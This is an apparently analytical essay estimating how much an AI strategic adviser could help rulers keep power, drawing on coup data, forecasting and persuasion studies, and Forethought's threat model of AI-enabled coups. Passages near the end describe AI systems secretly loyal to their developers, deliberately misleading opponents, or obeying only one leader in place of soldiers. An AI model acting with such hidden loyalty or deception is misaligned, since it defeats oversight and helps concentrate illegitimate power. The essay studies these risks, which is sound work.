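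Some countries will appear many times. Damiba's fall has a lot in common with other coups in Burkina Faso, so we can learn less from ten cases there than from ten in different countries. The researchers could limit how many cases they draw from each country and weight the results accordingly, or draw without a limit and account for the similarity when they calculate the margin of error.

They would also need a separate random sample of survivors to check the coders' estimates against real outcomes. Fearon notes that political scientists so often study only wars or only revolutions because they can compare each case with an imagined different outcome. He doesn't think this justifies the practice. Researchers can't learn from an imagined survivor that real survivors made the same mistake.

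The number of cases needed is manageable. If the chance that a ruler's failure was avoidable typically differs from the average by about 30 percentage points, a random sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Three randomly chosen cases would give a margin of at least 34 points. These margins cover only sampling error, and errors of judgement shared by all the coders would add to it.

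Detailed counterfactual studies take a long time, so researchers could code every failure briefly and study only some in depth. Suppose the brief coding labels 60 of 120 failures as avoidable and 60 as unavoidable. Detailed studies of 20 cases from each group then find that, with better strategy, the average chance of survival would have been 45 per cent for the "avoidable" cases and 15 per cent for the "unavoidable" ones. The estimated avoidable share is then 30 per cent, whereas the brief coding suggested 50 per cent.

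## What the estimates imply for the value of an AI adviser

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Most of the powers it describes have little to do with advice. AI systems might replace soldiers and officials and obey only one leader, or they might be secretly loyal to whoever built them. A few people might also gain sole access to AI that can design weapons or break into military networks.

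They list better political strategy as another advantage of sole access. A leader with a large workforce of AIs that surpass top human experts could use it to form alliances, win elections and exploit legal loopholes. They support this claim with reasoning and invented scenarios rather than data.

The avoidable share can give a rough idea of how much strategy is worth, but only if we separate advice from AI's other uses. An adviser helps a ruler choose among the options he has, while a robot army or a hacked communications network gives him new ones. The avoidable share covers only rulers who have already taken power, so it doesn't measure how much an adviser could help someone take it.

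### The most that advice could add

An adviser can save a ruler only if he would otherwise have fallen and could have avoided it. The most that advice can add is therefore

gain in survival ≤ failure rate × avoidable share

The actual gain is usually smaller, because no adviser catches everything and some advice does harm:

gain in survival = failure rate × avoidable share × capture rate − falls caused by bad advice

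The *capture rate* is the fraction of avoidable failures that the adviser would prevent. The last term is the share of all rulers who would have survived without the adviser but fall because they followed its advice.

In the invented cohort of 200 new rulers, 65 (32.5 per cent) fell within three years. If no ruler had dismissed a popular commander, between 15 and 40 of those falls would not have happened, depending on how often such a dismissal saves a ruler. The table shows what an adviser could add if this were the only mistake that mattered.

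| Rulers who survive three years | If 15 falls were avoidable | If 40 falls were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Adviser prevents half of the avoidable falls | 71.25% | 77.5% |
| Adviser prevents half, but its bad advice brings down 5 other rulers | 68.75% | 75% |
| Adviser prevents all the avoidable falls | 75% | 87.5% |

Even occasional bad advice can offset an adviser's benefit, because most of the rulers would have survived without one. An adviser that prevents half of 15 avoidable falls saves 7.5 rulers on average. It would cancel that gain if it brought down one in 18 of the 135 rulers who would have survived anyway.

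An adviser would need very good judgement to reach the top of the range, 40 avoidable falls, because that figure assumes that dismissing commanders also saves 25 rulers. An adviser that told every ruler to keep his commander would raise survival only to 75 per cent, the same as if 15 falls had been avoidable.

The range also covers only one type of mistake, so the true ceiling could be higher. Some of the 25 rulers who kept their commanders and fell may have been wrong to keep them. Under the assumptions that produce the figure of 40, dismissing the commander would have saved all 25, so an adviser with full knowledge could have prevented all 65 falls.

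The rate at which rulers fall limits how much an adviser could help, even if every fall was avoidable. Of the coup-installed leaders in Zhu's data who stayed in power for their first six months, at most about half lost it involuntarily within five years, so no adviser could have raised their five-year survival rate by more than about 50 percentage points. If a ruler's risk of falling is only 5 per cent, perfect advice could raise the chance of staying in power by at most 5 percentage points.

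The rulers in these records had ministers, officers and relatives to advise them, and the avoidable falls happened despite that advice. An AI system that only matched a competent minister might therefore add little for a ruler who already had one.

### Advice to people who run businesses

To prevent an avoidable fall, an adviser has to get enough information to see the danger, identify a better option and convince the ruler to take it. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each step, it prevents 51 per cent of avoidable falls. If it succeeds half the time, it prevents 12.5 per cent.

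Nobody seems to have measured a capture rate for rulers. The closest experiments involve business owners, who also face vague problems and have to decide which advice to follow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4 with small businesses in Kenya. The study ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners, according to the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half could ask the assistant any business question through WhatsApp, and the other half received an online training guide.

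On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker performers were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which often cost them more than they gained. The stronger performers chose ideas that suited their own business. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

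If rulers respond to advice in the same way, the capture rate could be lowest among the rulers with the most avoidable failures. A ruler who often makes mistakes probably lacks the judgement to tell the adviser's useful suggestions from the harmful ones. Generic advice is especially risky for rulers because opposite choices can both be mistakes. Treisman thinks that Louis-Philippe of France conceded too little and General Abboud of Sudan too much, so advice to compromise or to stand firm would have been wrong for one of them.

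A current system might do better than this trial suggests. GPT-4 is far weaker than the best models of 2026, and 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI. The researchers also think an assistant that knew more about each business might give less generic advice. On the other hand, a ruler may not get a second chance after a mistake, whereas an owner who wrongly cuts his prices can usually raise them again the next month.

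Newer evidence from start-ups is more favourable to AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups, researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

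This experiment tested whether firms benefit from learning where to use AI. It did not test AI's advice, but it does suggest that a ruler with access to a powerful system could waste much of its value by asking it the wrong things. The average gain may also be a poor guide to what a typical user would get, because the largest increases in revenue were among roughly the top tenth of firms.

Two more trials should add evidence on AI advice itself. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) describes one that gives entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI mentor. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana 2026) describes another, in Tanzania, which measures results after six months.

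### Forecasting events and forecasting consequences

A good adviser has to judge what is likely to happen, and AI systems have become much better at this. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions in early 2026. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

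In September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus finished 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts it uses all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But it is right that people might do better today, particularly if they also used AI.

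*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) raises a problem that matters more for rulers. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer them. No forecaster with enough results to test beat that price by more than chance could explain. A ruler who wonders whether his deputy is plotting has no market price to start from.

Tournament questions also tend to concern public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. Plots are secret, and plotters try to mislead anyone looking for them, so even an excellent forecaster might be able to give a ruler only a vague warning. If 32.5 per cent of rulers fall within three years at a steady rate, the average risk is about 1 per cent a month. If an adviser correctly identified the months when the danger was three times the average, about 97 of every 100 warnings would still come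 in months without a coup. A ruler who dismissed officers after each warning might provoke one.

The ruler also needs to know how his own choices would change the risk, which is a conditional question ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

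Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can be bad advice. An AI system might correctly predict that a ruler who dismisses a commander is likely to fall. If this is true only because rulers who do this tend to be weak already, keeping the commander would not make the ruler any safer.

The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure the effects that an AI system tries to predict. Nobody can replay a real ruler's decisions this way. A good result would be encouraging, but the game has fixed rules, while a ruler has to guess what his officers want and whom they will follow.

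### Simulated crises

Forecasting tournaments don't test how an AI system handles an opponent who responds to its moves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The action could differ from the announcement.

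The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models, but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. A ruler who chose an adviser for its success in slow negotiations might therefore get poor advice in an emergency.

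None of the models chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. If they advised rulers this way, they would miss some of the best options, because a ruler can sometimes avoid a coup by giving a discontented general something he wants. Payne also cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts and didn't allow for differences between opponents. These differences matter to a ruler because one colonel may accept a pension that would insult another.

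This is weak evidence about the capture rate. The models played each other rather than advising people, and each condition had only a handful of games. Developers have also released stronger models since then. Every game produced a clear winner, whereas a ruler and a general can both gain from a deal. A human ruler could also reject an adviser's reckless suggestion, but no one in the games could reject a model's reckless move.

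### Persuading the ruler and his allies

A more persuasive adviser could have a higher capture rate, because rulers would follow more of its good advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling almost 19,000 text conversations. AI shifted people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

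In the last experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false ones. A persuasive adviser could therefore lead a ruler to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

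AI could also go beyond advising the ruler and try to persuade other people on his behalf, but the effects may not last. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ruler could have the AI repeat its arguments, but his generals would be harder to persuade than these participants, who didn't know the persuader and risked little by changing their minds. A general may risk his life by trusting the ruler, and no argument can remove the ruler's motive to dismiss him later.

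### What an adviser cannot find out, and advice that rulers ignore

AI can read far more than a ruler's staff can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. An adviser like this might notice a contradiction between two official reports that a busy ruler would miss.

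An AI adviser depends on the information it receives. Officials who fear a ruler may hide bad news from him. Some plots also leave no written record, and a system that read every document in Beria's ministry might have found no trace of the plot against him, which his colleagues discussed in person.

The rough estimates for Ioannidis, Beria and Damiba illustrate how much information could matter. Averaged across the three men, the estimated chance of survival over three years is 5 to 28 per cent under the best choice given what each man knew, and 13 to 43 per cent under the best choice given what he could have found out. An adviser that reasoned perfectly from what the ruler already knew could have achieved only the lower range. To achieve the higher one, it would also have had to persuade him to make the right inquiries. Three hand-picked cases can't show how large this difference is for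 rulers in general.

Some rulers, such as Louis-Philippe and Moussa Traoré, ignored warnings from human advisers. An AI system that gave the same warnings would have saved them only if they had trusted it more than they trusted their ministers.

They might have done so, since a minister may want the ruler's job. But a ruler also has reasons to distrust an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. Forethought warns that a system with a secret loyalty could deliberately mislead its owner's opponents. A ruler who depended on foreign software could reasonably worry about both.

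The system may also refuse to help. Forethought recommends that developers train AI not to assist with coups and review how people use it over time. If these safeguards worked, the capture rate of the best systems would be close to zero for a ruler consolidating power illegally. He might turn to a weaker system without them, or disguise what he was doing, since some of the work that helps a ruler entrench himself looks much like ordinary politics, such as lobbying.

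Researchers could study unheeded advice separately from bad advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants play city managers. They make a forecast, can receive advice from AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. One part tests whether they will make the small effort of entering a code within a time limit to get advice. A version in which experienced officials make political decisions could show how often they fail to ask for advice, and how often they ask for it and then ignore it.

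### Why the ceiling may be too high

The ceiling assumes that only the ruler's behaviour changes. But his rivals could have AI advisers too, and so could the judges, party leaders and officers who want to defend the constitution against him. Suppose an adviser prevents 20 of the 65 falls in the cohort, leaving 155 survivors, and better-advised opponents then bring down one in ten of those survivors. About 140 of the 200 rulers, or 70 per cent, would survive, so survival would rise by about 2 percentage points instead of 10.

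This is partly why Forethought recommends sharing strategic capabilities widely. Its report argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same powerful AI, because people could keep each other in check.

A ruler and his opponents are unlikely to have equal access to AI advice. The ruler can give his AI adviser reports from the police and the army. A plotter who describes his plans to a commercial AI system has to worry that the company will read them or hand them to the government. The ruler may also be able to restrict which systems people can use. His opponents could run a system on their own computers, but it would probably be weaker and would still lack the state's information.

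Better advice to both sides wouldn't always hurt the ruler either. If a coup would result from misjudged strength, two well-informed sides should find it easier to reach a deal. But if the coup would result from a promise that nobody can believe, advice to the other side could make it more likely. In the earlier example, the general struck because a new palace guard was about to make him powerless. If he hadn't noticed this, he might have kept the peace until an adviser pointed it out.

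The objection seems strong for a ruler who uses the same AI as everyone else, and much weaker for one with sole access. The ceiling would therefore be closest to the truth under sole access, the situation that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most.

The ceiling should also be lower because advice may only postpone a fall until after the observation window. The rulers it saves are likely to be weaker than those who survived without it, so they would probably face more danger in later years.

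However, the adviser would still be there when the next threat came. The risk of removal also seems to decline as rulers stay in power. If this is because rulers become more secure, the three-year figures could understate the value of help during the first few years. But if it is only because weak rulers are removed early, most of the gain could disappear over a longer window.

### Why the ceiling may be too low

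Historians can count a fall as avoidable only if they can think of something the ruler could have done differently. An adviser better at strategy than any historian might find options they missed. For example, it might devise a guarantee that a suspicious general would believe, which would make some apparent commitment failures avoidable. Comparisons between rulers have a similar limit, because even rulers who avoided a known mistake may have used strategies far worse than the best possible ones.

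If so, the formula would still hold, because the avoidable share includes every feasible option, whether or not anyone has thought of it, but the estimate of that share would be too low. Historians, however, can read the letters and memoirs of both sides, often decades later, while the adviser has to decide with whatever the ruler can learn at the time. That advantage may offset the adviser's skill. Even an ingenious adviser also cannot create a guarantee that nobody has the power to enforce. The argument is therefore strongest for falls where the ruler had allies strong enough to enforce a deal but nobody worked out what the deal should be.

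Better odds of keeping power could also encourage more people to try to take it. Suppose that 45 per cent of coup attempts succeed, roughly in line with the Cline Center's record. If 67.5 per cent of the new rulers last three years, someone who attempts a coup has about a 30 per cent chance of taking power and keeping it that long. If an adviser raises three-year survival to 77.5 per cent, that chance rises to about 35 per cent.

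| | Without advisers | With advisers | With advisers and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts that succeed (45%) | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| New rulers who last three years | 30 | 35 | 42 |

In this invented example, the 20 extra attempts add more lasting takeovers than the improvement in survival does. The ceiling excludes these attempts because it measures only the benefit to someone who already holds power. An adviser that also helped coups succeed would add even more lasting takeovers.

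However, 5 extra points would probably not persuade many people to risk prison or death. Those who did join in would probably be weaker plotters, whose attempts would fail more often. The additional coups would also threaten other rulers who had only just taken power. Forethought argues that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This argument applies more to a large and obvious advantage, such as control of a robot army, than to somewhat better advice.

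AI could do the work of the people a ruler has to trust, which is the most serious reason to think the ceiling understates the danger. People who work for the state carry out most removals. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only the ruler, he would no longer need to convince generals that their posts were safe. That might prevent many falls that no adviser could have prevented.

AI that replaces soldiers would change the ruler's circumstances, which the formula holds fixed. The failure rate would fall, and past coups would be a poor guide to the new rate. A low avoidable share is therefore no reason to be reassured about this kind of AI.

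But a ruler would first have to survive the change. Officers who learned that machines were about to replace them would have reason to act early, like the general who struck before the palace guard was ready. The more completely the machines would replace them, the stronger that reason would be. An adviser might help the ruler time the change or hide it, but the ruler would still need people to build, install and maintain the systems, and any of those people could betray him.

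Even after the change, the ruler would have to trust whoever controlled the software. Forethought describes how a developer could build a secret loyalty into military AI, or how someone with superior hacking ability could take it over. A ruler who had replaced his generals might lose power to an engineer. Still, he would depend on far fewer people than rulers do today, and we can't infer how often he would fall from the share of past failures that were avoidable.
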